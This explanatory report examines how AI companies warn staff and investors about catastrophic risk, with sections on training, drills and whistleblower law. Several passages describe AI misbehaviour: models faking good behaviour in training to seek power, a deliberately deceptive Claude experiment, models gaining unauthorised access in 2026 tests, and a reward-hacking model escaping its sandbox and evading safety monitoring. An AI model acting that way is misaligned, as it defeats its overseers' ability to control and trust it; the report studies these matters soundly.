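# How AI companies inform employees and investors about catastrophic risk, and what effect it has

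## Why AI companies inform staff and investors about catastrophic risk

Several of the companies that build the most capable artificial intelligence systems tell their employees and shareholders that the technology could kill very large numbers of people or escape human control. In November 2025, OpenAI wrote that it treats the risks of superintelligent systems as "potentially catastrophic" (quoted in Future of Life Institute, *Indicator Extreme Risk Transparency Engagement*, 2025). In October 2026, Anthropic warned prospective shareholders of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" (reported in Nolan, *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, 2026). Such warnings appear in staff training, internal debates, talks with private investors and stock market filings.

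### What the warnings are about

Catastrophic risk is the chance that an AI system causes or enables mass deaths or damage on a comparable scale. Suppose a small group wants to release a dangerous virus but lacks the training to make one. With expert help from an AI model at each step, the group succeeds, and the virus kills a hundred thousand people before doctors contain it. The world survives this catastrophe but is much worse off.

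California's threshold is much lower. *California SB 53* (2025), a law on developers of the largest models, reproduced in the AGORA archive, counts a risk as catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also involve a model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user. An employee who reads "catastrophic risk" in a compliance document may therefore be reading about a cyberattack that causes only property damage.

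Existential risk is the chance of human extinction or of a permanent loss of humanity's prospects. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) includes lasting disempowerment and a collapse too severe to recover from. It describes one pathway in which people deliberately give AI control of critical systems. For example, a government might give a model a role in nuclear command, lose control of it, and end up in a war whose survivors cannot rebuild.

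In an AI takeover, AI systems gain power that humans cannot take back. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) gives the usual mechanism: a model whose goals conflict with human interests works out that it will do better by faking good behaviour during training and seeking power afterwards. The AI researcher Dan Hendrycks, quoted in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025), has described a later stage in which agents work their way into power grids and financial systems until people can no longer easily switch them off. A takeover would be an existential catastrophe even if nobody died. According to *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026), enough disruption can also cause humans to lose control without any AI gaining it.

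### What staff and investors can do

Employees can resign, refuse a task or speak out. Losing them is expensive. *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, by thezvi, put Anthropic's headcount at about 5,300 in September 2026, which comes to more than $6.6 million of yearly revenue per employee. Speaking out can have a wider effect than leaving. That same month, researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and posted on X that the industry was gambling with people's lives. Prospect's *We're all going to die, but not from AI* attributes a season of political scrambling to his resignation.

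Investors can withhold money, vote or sue, though a company's legal form determines how much voting and suing can achieve. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors must balance shareholders' returns against a stated public purpose. Vox explained in 2023 that this status gives it some protection if shareholders sue over profits it chose not to make. Public shareholders' votes also have little effect, so they can do little beyond buying, holding or selling shares. Under the structure in Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the founders control 50.1% of the votes on ordinary matters, and a trust without a financial stake elects most of the directors.

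Staff and investors can use these powers to push a company toward more caution or less. An engineer can quit because the company released a dangerous model, or because it refused to release one and her shares lost value.

### Karnofsky's argument

The main argument for telling staff and investors early comes from Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. His essay *What AI companies can do today to help with the most important century* (Karnofsky, 2023), published on his blog Cold Takes in February 2023, starts with a situation an AI company may one day face, in which it has a model that would earn a fortune but might be very dangerous, and the right thing to do is to hold the model back.

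Investors and employees can also influence that choice. In an ordinary corporation, the shareholders can replace the board, the board can replace the chief executive, and someone can sue over the forgone profit. Many employees own shares as well. If all these people first hear about the sacrifice when the company has to make it, they have strong reason to fight it. Karnofsky wrote that he would not want to run a company with "lots of angry employees and investors asking about the value of their equity shares", and that angry insiders might leak dangerous information. Employees can force a reversal. At OpenAI in November 2023, their threat to leave helped bring back the chief executive whom the board had just dismissed.

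Karnofsky's remedy was to set expectations before anything is at stake. A company can choose employees and investors who seem likely to accept a costly decision. It can tell staff which dangers may arise, what it might do about them, and why. It can work out in advance when it would stop training more powerful models and whom it would notify. It can also make public or internal commitments, though he thought these should generally be non-binding because nobody can foresee the details well enough. He argued that even a non-binding commitment makes the right decision somewhat more likely when another choice would be more profitable.

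This argument is sensible, but Karnofsky gave no example of a prepared workforce standing by its company through a real loss. He said he could name more than one company that had made a serious effort at each of his suggestions, but he declined to name any. He also disclosed that his wife worked at Anthropic, had worked at OpenAI, and held equity in both. He has since joined Anthropic himself.

Growth makes the plan harder to carry out. In a discussion of *irresponsible companies can be made of responsible employees*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, a commenter who works at OpenAI reported that the company had roughly doubled in size every year that they had worked there, and that leaders find it really hard to make employees believe specific things. If a company doubles in a year, only half of its staff were there when leaders set expectations the year before. Investors present a similar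 problem, because a company can choose its private backers but not who buys its shares on an exchange.

A frank warning could also undermine the plan by driving away the people who would have supported a delay. The same commenter wrote that many people who worry about extinction refuse to join OpenAI, and that those who care a lot often end up stressed and leave, though this pattern may not be general.

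Two other purposes do not depend on a future confrontation. The first is to detect problems early. Under SB 53, a critical safety incident includes a model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk. Engineers who know that models might do this have a reason to report a strange log entry as a possible incident, when they would otherwise probably file it as a bug.

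The other purpose is consent. People who build or fund something that might kill them have a fair claim to know about the danger, whatever they then decide. But a company can get consent only from the people it asks. Justin Brown argued in *Anthropic's prospectus warns of "existential risks to humanity"* (Direct Message News, 2026) that share buyers got a warning because securities law requires one, but that nobody asked the rest of the public to consent.

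### The case against warning

Warnings about catastrophic risk can help sell AI. Serazio (2026), in *AI might "kill us all." That's still a savvy sales pitch*, accepted that the fears may be real but argued that they still work as advertising, because investors paying for the most powerful technology in history want to hear that it is powerful, and a system that could end civilisation should certainly be able to handle tasks like answering emails. Richard Seymour, in Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026), likewise interpreted insiders' talk of extinction as a claim that their own work is supremely important and deserves unprecedented investment. The psychologist Gary Marcus told Agence France-Presse that OpenAI's and Anthropic's talk of a slowdown struck him as "pre-IPO marketing" meant to soothe a public that had turned against AI (*OpenAI, Anthropic warn of AI dangers*,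 The Star, 2026).

*It's Time to Bring Some Sanity to the AI Risk Conversation*, published in the newsletter Big Technology, disputes the claim that such warnings are marketing, because they invite hearings and pauses just when the companies need to grow and list their shares. The two views are partly about different audiences, since the same warning can alarm legislators and excite investors. None of these writers measured the effect on either group. Anthropic's filing fits the marketing explanation poorly in one respect, because on thezvi's close reading the company mentioned existential risk only briefly there and played down the danger it would be expected to emphasize.

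Karnofsky suggested testing any decision that a company presents as good for humanity by asking whether the wish to commercialise successfully could alone justify it. Many warnings fail this test because a purely commercial firm might issue them too, but they could still be true. He also noted that if caution brings good publicity, enough people must care about the risk, and he thought this mattered a lot.

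Critics also accuse AI companies of using warnings to influence regulation. Kayser-Bril (2026), in *How "existential risk" became the AI industry's most successful strategy*, argued that AI executives talk up future dangers to draw attention away from present harms such as discrimination and deepfakes, and to present themselves as the only people able to control what they build. He relies mostly on the timing of events. In September 2023 European Commission President Ursula von der Leyen repeated the extinction warning and praised the industry's voluntary rules, and some months later she pushed to weaken the AI Act, the European Union's AI law. That sequence is suggestive, but other pressures could have produced it. David Sacks, formerly the Trump administration's top AI adviser, has made nearly the opposite complaint, that Anthropic spreads fear to win regulation that would sideline its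 competitors.

Warnings can also speed up the AI race. Karnofsky worried that hype would send money to incautious companies, and that people would conclude roughly that "AI is powerful and scary" and so people like themselves had better build it. He therefore advised preparing staff and investors while avoiding hype. A company can do both in a private briefing, but not in a stock market filing, which rivals and their backers also read.

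Something similar may happen in recruitment. The LessWrong essay lists very high pay and the chance to shape the future of the universe among the inducements that could overcome a person's reluctance to gamble with the world. One commenter there observed that employees at many AI companies believe their own employer would use power better than whoever would replace it. They cannot all be right, but someone who believes this about a company would see a description of the danger as a reason to work there.

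Warnings can also shift responsibility from the company to the people it warned. If harm follows, the company can point to the warning. Investors who bought anyway will find it harder to claim they were deceived, and engineers who stayed will seem to have accepted the risk voluntarily, though neither group may have had any real means of preventing the harm. Compensation may not be available either. Nolan reported that Anthropic told investors the insurance industry as a whole might lack the capacity to cover a catastrophic AI incident. The objection about responsibility is strongest when a company only lists dangers. It is weaker against Karnofsky's proposal, in which the company also says what it would give up.

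Finally, a bad warning can make people less receptive to better ones. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, blamed a backlash that polarised the subject on people who sensationalised the risk in 2023 and 2024, using quasi-religious language and calling for extreme action on weak evidence.

### Education, disclosure and persuasion

Much of this disagreement comes from treating disclosure, education and persuasion as one activity. Disclosure puts a fact on the record for people with a right to it, whether or not they read it. SB 53, for instance, requires large developers to publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments when they release a new model, and forbids materially false or misleading statements about the risk. Education aims at understanding. An employee who has learned how a model might fake good behaviour in training can recognise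 a new instance and explain it to a colleague, but may still decide that the concern is overblown. Persuasion aims to get people to believe or do something, so it fails if the listener understands everything and disagrees.

Karnofsky called his proposal education, but its purpose is a workforce that will accept hard decisions, which makes it close to persuasion. That is fine if the company gives its evidence. Without evidence, people may be swayed by a speaker's authority or by a number while learning very little about the risk. After Coxon resigned, his colleague Evan Hubinger put the chance that AI wipes out humanity within a decade above 10 per cent, and Prospect complained that hardly anyone had asked where such claims came from. Big Technology called such estimates guesswork that looks like mathematics because it has a percentage sign.

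The first of four questions to ask about any warning is whether the company states the risk. Some leaders plainly have, since Amodei and several of his co-founders signed a public statement on extinction risk, though signing a public statement is not the same as telling their own staff and shareholders.

Employees and investors can understand a warning about catastrophic risk only if they know whether "catastrophic" means a billion-dollar cyberattack or human extinction, and how either might happen.

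The OpenAI commenter thought that for most people a job is just a job, and that they have no strong beliefs about where their work is going.

Believing in the risk may not be enough to change a decision, especially an investor's. Shareholders can lose only what they paid for their shares, so the LessWrong essay concludes that, from a purely financial point of view, the destruction of the world is no worse than a bankruptcy.

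## How companies teach employees about the risk

An employee of an AI company might learn about catastrophic risk from a course, an argument with a colleague, an internal report or an emergency drill. Companies have publicly described some of these, often in only a sentence. None of the companies discussed here appears to have published a test of what its employees learned. The best evidence on whether such teaching works therefore comes from a survey of AI experts, most of them academics, and from studies of ordinary workplace accidents.

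### Hiring and onboarding

The easiest way to get a workforce that understands the danger is to hire people who already do. Karnofsky proposed in Cold Takes that companies screen applicants for willingness to accept costly decisions, but this selects for attitude more than knowledge, and applicants can guess the right answer.

In 2025 Google DeepMind announced *A short course on AGI safety from the GDM Alignment team* and ended the announcement with an invitation to apply for jobs as research scientists and engineers. People who apply this way have at least encountered the arguments about AI risk. But a company that wants to hold back a profitable model also needs its accountants and sales staff to accept the delay, and few of them will have been recruited through a course on alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what people intend.

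OpenAI, at least in its early years, tied employees' pay to how well they adhered to its charter, which declares that the company's "primary fiduciary duty is to humanity". This is according to a Slashdot excerpt of *The Messy, Secretive Reality behind OpenAI's Bid to Save the World* (Hao, 2020), an MIT Technology Review article based on nearly three dozen interviews. A pay rule reaches every employee, but someone can adhere to a charter without understanding the danger behind it, and an employee who thought the charter underrated the risk would have had a financial reason to keep quiet. Hao also found a gap between what OpenAI professed and how it behaved in private, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI's flagging techno-utopianianism exposes tensions between business and public benefits* (2020). If she was right, the pay rule did not make the company itself follow the charter.

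Onboarding should also reach everyone, because every new employee goes through it. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's safety framework, lists seven governance measures, none of which is onboarding or other staff training. Anthropic may well train new employees about the risk, but outsiders cannot tell from the framework whether or when a new lawyer, for example, hears about AI takeover.

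Anthropic has also described staff education about a different threat, the one employees pose to its models. Its page of policy updates (Anthropic, 2026) still lists non-binding security plans from October 2024, which include educating employees about insider risk (the danger that someone on the payroll steals or sabotages something) and rewarding people who report it.

### Google DeepMind's course

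The Google DeepMind course lasts 75 minutes and consists of short recorded talks, with a workbook of exercises. It is about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people at most intellectual work. The first main part, about 28 minutes long, explains why such a system might become dangerous. One talk covers instrumental subgoals, which are steps that help with almost any goal, such as staying switched on. Another covers two ways a system can end up with the wrong goal. In specification gaming, it follows its instructions literally but in a way nobody intended. In goal misgeneralisation, it learns a goal that happened to fit its training and keeps pursuing it in situations where it no longer fits.

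The outline lists deliberate planning towards a misaligned goal as a source of extreme risk. Accounts of a takeover usually begin with such planning, though the outline does not use the word "takeover."

Most of the remaining time, about 45 minutes, goes to what Google DeepMind does about the problem, including monitoring, tests for dangerous capabilities, and interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model). Learners therefore spend longer on the remedies than on the danger. That makes sense for people who may later work on the remedies, but it could lead others to think the problem is under control.

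A reader of the announcement shared an answer to the exercise on instrumental subgoals. It described an AI chess teacher that is meant to bring a pupil up to a good club standard, but whose actual goal is to play as many moves as possible. The AI would drag games out, confuse the pupil with needlessly complicated moves, and let the pupil improve just enough not to quit. The writer understood the idea well enough to invent a new example, but one forum volunteer's answer is little evidence of how well the average learner understands it. The course also has a three-minute quiz on types of alignment failure, but the announcement gives no scores. It describes the course as for students, researchers and professionals, and does not say whether Google DeepMind's own staff have to take it.

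### Talks and debates

Employees who argue with one another can discover that they have overestimated or underestimated the risk. A reporter from Vox watched such an argument at Anthropic in the summer of 2023. Evan Hubinger, the researcher whose estimate of the extinction risk drew attention three years later, was telling the company's alignment team about his plan to build a deceptive version of Claude, Anthropic's model. It would have an ordinary public goal, such as giving helpful answers, and a hidden goal of using the word "paperclip" as often as possible. The researchers would then train it in the standard way, using human ratings to steer it towards better answers, and see whether the deception survived.

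Jared Kaplan, a co-founder who was leading the meeting, warned Hubinger not to assume that deception would survive training, since simple deception might disappear just because it is inefficient. Hubinger agreed, but replied that if it did disappear, the team might have failed to build a good enough deceiver. The engineers in the room learned about the risk, whether or not they became more worried, because they heard a claim about how AI takeover could happen, a co-founder's objection, and a reason why the obvious experiment could mislead them.

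However, the audience was the alignment team, for whom this was normal work. A colleague in finance doesn't benefit unless someone invites her. Google DeepMind (2025) has an internal AGI Safety Council, led by its co-founder Shane Legg, which presumably gives some senior people a place for similar discussions, but councils are intentionally small.

Hao reported that OpenAI's staff voted every year on when AGI would arrive, and that half the lab bet on a date within 15 years. Most people saw the vote as a fun way to bond. It would have shown employees how far apart their forecasts were, but not whether their colleagues thought AGI would be dangerous or why.

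Outsiders rarely learn what leaders tell the whole company in meetings. Kaplan's exchange with Hubinger shows a leader at work, but in a small meeting on a technical question. A chief executive's speech would reach many more people, and few of them would feel free to object as Kaplan did.

### Risk reports

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's framework, in force since February 2026, requires the company to publish a Risk Report every three to six months. Each report covers how Anthropic's models might cause a catastrophe, test results, safeguards and the overall level of risk, and explains why the company believes the benefits justify going ahead. The public version has some passages removed, but Anthropic promises the full text to its "regular-clearance staff". It also shares its Frontier Safety Roadmap, which sets out the company's safety goals, with all full-time employees.

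This framework uses "catastrophic" for much more severe harm than California's law does. Anthropic's examples include existential threats and the destabilisation of global systems. The framework comes closest to discussing AI takeover under the heading of sabotage, where it describes AI systems with wide access and moderate skill at deceiving people. Such a system might interfere with the training of its successors, or with the evidence people use to judge whether those successors are safe, and so make a later global catastrophe much more likely.

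Anthropic has to share the reports, but the framework does not require anyone to read them. The general staff receive the final version after it is approved by the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the framework. The experts who draft a report and the internal reviewers who look for its weak points probably learn far more, because they debate the evidence before the decision is final.

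The framework gives ordinary employees who have seen its full text one role, as they can object if the public version leaves out something important. To do so, they would have to compare two technical documents and judge what an outside safety researcher needs to know, which is hard without preparation. In early 2026, Anthropic added an easier option by giving staff a way to ask informally whether something might violate the framework.

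### Drills

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) set out how the company would track and guard against catastrophic risks. It promised regular safety drills "to stress-test against the pressures of our business and our own ...", as quoted in thezvi's *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*.

OpenAI's drills would have tested whether people do the right thing when it costs the company money, which is harder than following a known routine in a fire drill. For example, organisers might tell managers one morning that a model due for release the next day has failed a biological weapons test, and that a competitor launched yesterday. The drill would show who suggests rerunning the test until the model passes, and how long it takes anyone to cancel the launch.

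Recognising the danger is not much use to employees who cannot stop anything. thezvi proposed requiring four groups to each approve a risky deployment, and giving each a "big red button" to halt things in an emergency. He cited the Challenger space shuttle, whose engineers could advise against the launch but could not veto it.

OpenAI assigned the drills to its Preparedness Team. The promise alone does not show that the team ever ran a drill, that it still runs them, or that anyone outside the team would have had to take part.

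Anthropic now commits to less in this area than it once did. An earlier version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* committed the company to developing internal safety procedures for incident scenarios. The governance measures in version 3.0 include neither such procedures nor drills, and the changes Anthropic lists for the three later versions don't add any. The 2024 security plans did include simulated attacks, some by someone playing an insider, but those test a company's defences more than its employees' judgement.

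Karnofsky suggested practising on hard decisions that companies already face, such as whether to publish a research breakthrough or which safety researchers should get access to a model. These come up regularly and have real stakes, so a company would find out quickly whether its process works. But they are much smaller than the decision to give up a fortune, so a process that works for them could still fail there.

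### After the incidents of 2026

In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems in three incidents during testing. Days later the UK's AI Security Institute reported that another Anthropic model had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company responded by pausing some tests and some training, and it built software that blocks a model's attempts to escape its test environment and alerts a human. It also asked outside testers to tell models explicitly what they may and may not touch. The post mentions no new course, briefing or drill for staff.

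Many employees had already received a practical education that spring. In April Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and rotated some researchers into safeguards and security. Each team had to meet strict criteria before returning to its previous work. The company also froze changes to its training environments, the simulated tasks in which a model earns rewards, for roughly a month, and asked the people who had built them to test and repair them. It flagged more than 10 per cent of the environments for problems such as tasks that a model could pass by cheating. The reassigned employees could hardly avoid this education, but Anthropic made the changes to fix its systems, and the post does not discuss what the engineers learned about the risk.

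Anthropic admits in the post that human reviewers dismissed automated warnings about some faulty environments as false alarms, so models kept training on faulty tasks for longer than they should have. An experiment by the company suggests how much this can matter. Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 environments that allowed cheating, and in later simulations the model broke out of its sandbox, attacked other systems and tried to get round safety monitoring. The company is now tightening the criteria for dismissing a warning. This may do more good than lecturing employees, but someone will still have to judge whether each warning meets the criteria.

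In a later assessment of the incidents, Anthropic announced that it would regularly publish what it learns about how its models behave. Those reports could teach employees better than thought experiments do, because sceptical employees cannot dismiss real events as hypothetical.

### Do people who know more worry more?

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) tested whether AI experts who are familiar with safety research are also more concerned. Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published at NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference, and 111 responded. About two thirds of the respondents were academics, 16 per cent worked in industry and 9 per cent were safety researchers, most of whom came from a single fellowship programme in Cambridge. The survey is therefore better evidence about the profession AI companies hire from than about their employees.

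Respondents rated how well they knew four concepts from safety research.

| Concept | Meaning | Knew it well or fairly well | Had at most heard of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI alignment problem | Making AI systems reliably pursue human values and interests | 47% | 33% |
| Scalable oversight | Supervising AI systems that are more capable than people | 23% | 58% |
| Instrumental convergence | The tendency of intelligent agents to pursue certain subgoals, such as self-preservation, whatever their main goal | 21% | 63% |
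| Coherent extrapolated volition | The proposal that AI should pursue what humanity would want if it were wiser and better informed | 8% | 77% |

Twenty-one per cent knew instrumental convergence well or fairly well, and many others had heard of it. Field wrongly states in the abstract that only 21 per cent had heard of it.

These figures partly measure familiarity with vocabulary. About 43 per cent of the same experts had never heard of empirical risk minimisation, a standard idea in their own field, or had only heard of it. 51 per cent agreed that drives towards self-preservation and control will emerge in sufficiently advanced AI, more than twice the share who knew the technical term for this idea well.

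Respondents also rated nine statements about AI. 77 per cent agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, but 43 per cent agreed that such risks are generally overstated. If the same people answered both questions, at least a fifth of them must have agreed with both statements. The two views are compatible, but the overlap makes the 77 per cent figure weak evidence that respondents were alarmed.

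People who knew more about safety tended to worry more. Among those familiar with scalable oversight, 15 per cent agreed that we can always just turn off an AI that behaves badly, compared with 41 per cent of the rest. But only about 25 of the 111 respondents (23 per cent) were familiar with scalable oversight, so the 15 per cent represents around four people. Across the whole sample, familiarity with instrumental convergence had a correlation of −0.23 with the view that the risks are overstated, which accounts for about 5 per cent of the variation in people's answers.

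Field suggested that some scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity with the research than from disagreement with it. His data fit that explanation, but they fit the reverse equally well, since people who are already worried have more reason to read about safety. The safety researchers, who numbered about ten at most, also know these terms from their work and presumably chose it because they were concerned. A few such people can produce much of a modest correlation.

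The survey also included an experiment that tested more directly whether teaching changes minds. Respondents spent up to five minutes on one of four randomly assigned readings, then rated the nine statements again. Three of the readings were warnings: an excerpt by the computer scientist Stuart Russell on alignment, an essay by the technologist Bill Joy that focused on other technologies, and a vivid near-future scenario by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher. The fourth, a magazine article on AI that mentioned neither AGI nor extinction, was the comparison. Concern rose slightly afterwards, but the rise could have been due to chance, and the readings did not differ significantly in their effects. One participant complained of a reading that "There is no evidence, just the usual dramatic narrativization of events."

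Only 87 people got past the reading, or about 22 for each text, so the experiment could have detected only a large effect. Reading a text for five minutes is also much more like reading a company email than taking a course, let alone working beside safety researchers for a year. Still, the experiment suggests that companies should not expect such an email to have much effect.

### Lessons from workplace safety

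Researchers on industrial accidents have studied training for much longer, and they can count injuries. *Development and Initial Validation of the Safety Training Engagement Scale (STE-S)* describes a 2006 review of this work by Burke and colleagues, which ranked training methods by how actively workers take part. Lectures, videos and pamphlets were the least engaging, feedback and interactive computer lessons were in the middle, and hands-on practice was the most. More engaging methods taught workers more and did more to reduce accidents and illness, but the results for how safely people worked were mixed. Overall, Burke and colleagues judged the most engaging methods about three times as effective as the least engaging.

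In that ranking, a Risk Report and Google DeepMind's recorded talks belong with pamphlets, and Google DeepMind's exercises belong somewhat higher. A realistic drill or a month spent repairing faulty training environments would be near the top.

A newer systematic review, *Safety interventions for the prevention of accidents at work*, is more cautious. It found only two high-quality studies of safety training, both comparing trained and untrained workers before and after the training. Among Swedish telephone repair workers, accidents had fallen two years after the training. Young and inexperienced workers who learned to use case cutters had slightly fewer cuts, but the difference was not statistically significant. The review found limited evidence that training has no effect in the short term and moderate evidence that it has an effect in the medium term.

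Workers who learn more about safety also don't always behave more safely, according to earlier research cited in *Tailoring Safety Training Material to Migrant Farmworkers*. *Safety Compliance in a Sample of Italian Mechanical Companies* reports that few studies in this area are well made, and that those on knowledge and attitudes have the worst weaknesses. Knowledge and attitudes are also the outcomes an AI company would most easily measure with a quiz.

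A deeper reason to doubt that these results apply to AI catastrophes is that none has happened. A factory can count cuts before and after a course and drop the course if nothing changes. An AI company that trains its staff and then suffers no catastrophe learns almost nothing about whether the training worked, because there would most likely have been no catastrophe without it. The right behaviour is also much less clear than how to hold a case cutter. Experts disagree about what an engineer should do when a model seems to be faking good behaviour, and about whether it is faking at all. An engineer who spots a dangerous model also usually has to persuade someone else to stop it, while a warehouse worker can use a cutter safely without anyone's agreement.

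Smaller failures are common enough to count, though. Anthropic's reviewers wrongly dismissed warnings about faulty environments, and a company could measure such mistakes directly. The Italian study tested workers' knowledge before and after the training and had observers record what they did on the job. An AI company could similarly slip environments with known faults in among sound ones and count how many of the faulty ones its reviewers approve before and after a course.

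Such a test would show whether employees can recognise a problem, but not whether they would support cancelling a launch that the value of their shares depends on. A drill could test this better, but participants would still know that their money was not at risk.

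## What employees must be told and what they may disclose

An employee who recognises a dangerous test result can do little about it without telling someone who can stop the release and, if that person ignores the warning, a regulator. A company can prevent both disclosures with a contract or the threat of dismissal. Until California acted in 2025, employees who wanted to warn about AI had to rely on general whistleblower law, which mostly protects people who report rule-breaking.

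### OpenAI's exit agreements

In May 2024 Vox reported that OpenAI asked departing employees to sign an agreement never to criticise the company or reveal that they had signed it. Those who refused risked losing their vested equity, the stake in OpenAI they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left that spring, refused to sign and expected to lose about 85 per cent of his family's wealth.

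Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote on X that the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity and that he had not known about the clause. Vox then published company documents that contained such terms and bore his signature. OpenAI soon told former employees that they would keep their equity, and released them from their promise not to criticize the company unless it had made the same promise to them. Altman's first point is a weak defence, because the threat of losing equity could keep former employees quiet without being carried out.

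In June, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They argued that ordinary whistleblower protection was not enough because it focuses on illegal activity, while many of the dangers that worried them were legal. They asked AI companies for four commitments:

- not to forbid criticism about risk, or punish it financially
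- to set up an anonymous way to reach the board, regulators and an independent expert organisation
- to support a culture of open criticism
- not to retaliate against staff who go public after other routes have failed

The signatories accepted that companies may protect trade secrets and that staff should try an anonymous reporting process first, once an adequate one exists. The letter therefore asked for less than a general right for employees to publish any concern.

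In July, whistleblowers complained about OpenAI to the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). They alleged that the company's agreements required employees to get its consent before giving confidential information to federal authorities, and to waive government whistleblower rewards. They cited SEC Rule 21F-17, which forbids impeding anyone from reporting a possible securities law violation to SEC staff. It expressly covers threats to enforce a confidentiality agreement, so OpenAI could not defend itself by showing that it had never enforced one. The rule also applies to companies that have not listed their shares. OpenAI answered that its policies protected employees' right to make such disclosures, and that it had already removed the non-disparagement terms from its exit paperwork.

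However, the rule protects only communication with the SEC about securities law, so an engineer who thinks a model could help someone build a weapon may have no securities issue to report.

### California

SB 53, in force since January 2026, lets some employees report a danger even if nobody has broken a law. The danger must come from a catastrophic risk, which the law limits to risks of a single incident with more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in property damage.

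The text in AGORA also requires the risk to be foreseeable and material. It excludes lawful activity by the federal government, and information that a model gives out if people can already find much the same thing elsewhere. A fall in the value of a company's shares does not count towards the billion dollars. An employee who fears that people will slowly hand control of the economy to AI, but who cannot point to a specific incident, probably has nothing to report under this definition.

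SB 53 protects only "covered employees", those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. This clearly includes a researcher who tests models for biological weapons knowledge, but probably not a payments engineer who finds the results of those tests in a shared folder. California's general whistleblower law still lets the engineer report a violation. The section does not mention contractors.

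Covered employees may report a concern to the state's Attorney General, a federal authority, a person with authority over them, or another covered employee with the power to investigate or fix the problem. They need reasonable cause to believe either that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety, or that the company has broken SB 53's transparency rules. The company may not punish them for reporting or use a contract to prevent them from doing so. These protections apply at every frontier developer, meaning a company that has trained, or started training, a model with more than 10^26 computing operations.

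SB 53 does not list journalists or the public among the recipients of protected disclosures. An exit agreement like OpenAI's would violate the law if it stopped a covered employee from writing to the Attorney General, but SB 53 alone would not stop a company from paying an employee not to speak publicly.

Companies must tell covered employees about these rights. They can display a notice in every workplace, give new staff an equivalent notice and periodically send one to remote workers. Alternatively, they can send everyone a written notice at least once a year and make sure each person acknowledges it. The notice covers rights and responsibilities, but it does not have to explain how a model might evade control or what a suspicious result looks like, so a company can comply without teaching its staff anything about the risk itself.

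Developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue must also provide an anonymous reporting channel. An employee needs only a good-faith belief to use it, a lower standard than the reasonable cause required for protection against retaliation. The company must update the employee every month on its investigation and its response. At least once a quarter, it must share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors, leaving out any officer or director whom the employee accuses.

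That last duty gives directors a source of information that does not depend entirely on the chief executive. But the channel is internal, and the law does not require an outside body to run it. Three months is also a long time to wait when a company may be about to release a model.

An employee can sue if the company punishes her for making a report. She first has to show that the report more likely than not contributed to the punishment. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have punished her anyway for legitimate reasons. The court can order temporary relief while the case continues, and when deciding whether to do so, it must consider whether the punishment would discourage her colleagues from making reports. If she wins, the court can make the company pay her lawyers' fees.

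Developers must also report some information to the state themselves, whether or not an employee blows the whistle. Frontier developers must report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, and must alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. Large developers must regularly send the office a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. The office also accepts incident reports from the public. But SB 53 does not list the office among the recipients to whom a covered employee may safely disclose, so an employee who reports there may have to rely on the general whistleblower law.

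From January 2027, the Attorney General must publish anonymised information each year about the reports covered employees make. This should give outsiders their first official evidence of whether anyone uses the new right.

### New York

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It uses the same definition of catastrophic risk as California but has no section on employees.

As introduced in March 2025, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (2025) would have protected a large developer's workers from retaliation for reporting risks. It covered all employees, corporate officers, and the contractors and unpaid advisers who work on the risk of critical harm. They could have told the company or the state's attorney general about a substantial risk of such harm, even if the company was complying with the law. A court could have awarded an employee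 up to $10,000 for each act of retaliation.

This section was already missing from the New York State Senate's later print of the bill (2025), which lawmakers passed in June 2025 and Governor Kathy Hochul signed that December. Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) mistakenly attributes the removal to the amendments Hochul signed in March 2026. The New York State Senate's amended text of 2026 does not restore the section. Because the later negotiations replaced much of the bill with California's wording, it would be easy to conclude wrongly that the governor had negotiated the removal of the protections.

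The bill's sponsor, Alex Bores, gave a different reason. According to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026), his office believed that New York's Labor Law already covered most, if not all, of the same conduct. He has a good case, because Section 740 of that law protects employees, former employees and many independent contractors who tell a supervisor or public body about a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. A payments engineer in New York may therefore have better protection than one in San Francisco. But New York does not require companies to run an anonymous reporting channel and pass the reports to directors.

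RAISE is stricter than SB 53 about reporting by the company itself. A developer must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours, and New York can fine it up to $3 million for a repeated violation. California's maximum is $1 million for any violation.

### The European Union

The European Union addresses workplace culture more directly, in its code of practice for general-purpose AI. Developers can use the code to show that they comply with the AI Act, or choose another way to meet their obligations. The chairs who led the drafting called it "a voluntary tool" in a statement on artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*. The European Commission describes the code's safety chapter as relevant only to the small number of companies with the most advanced models.

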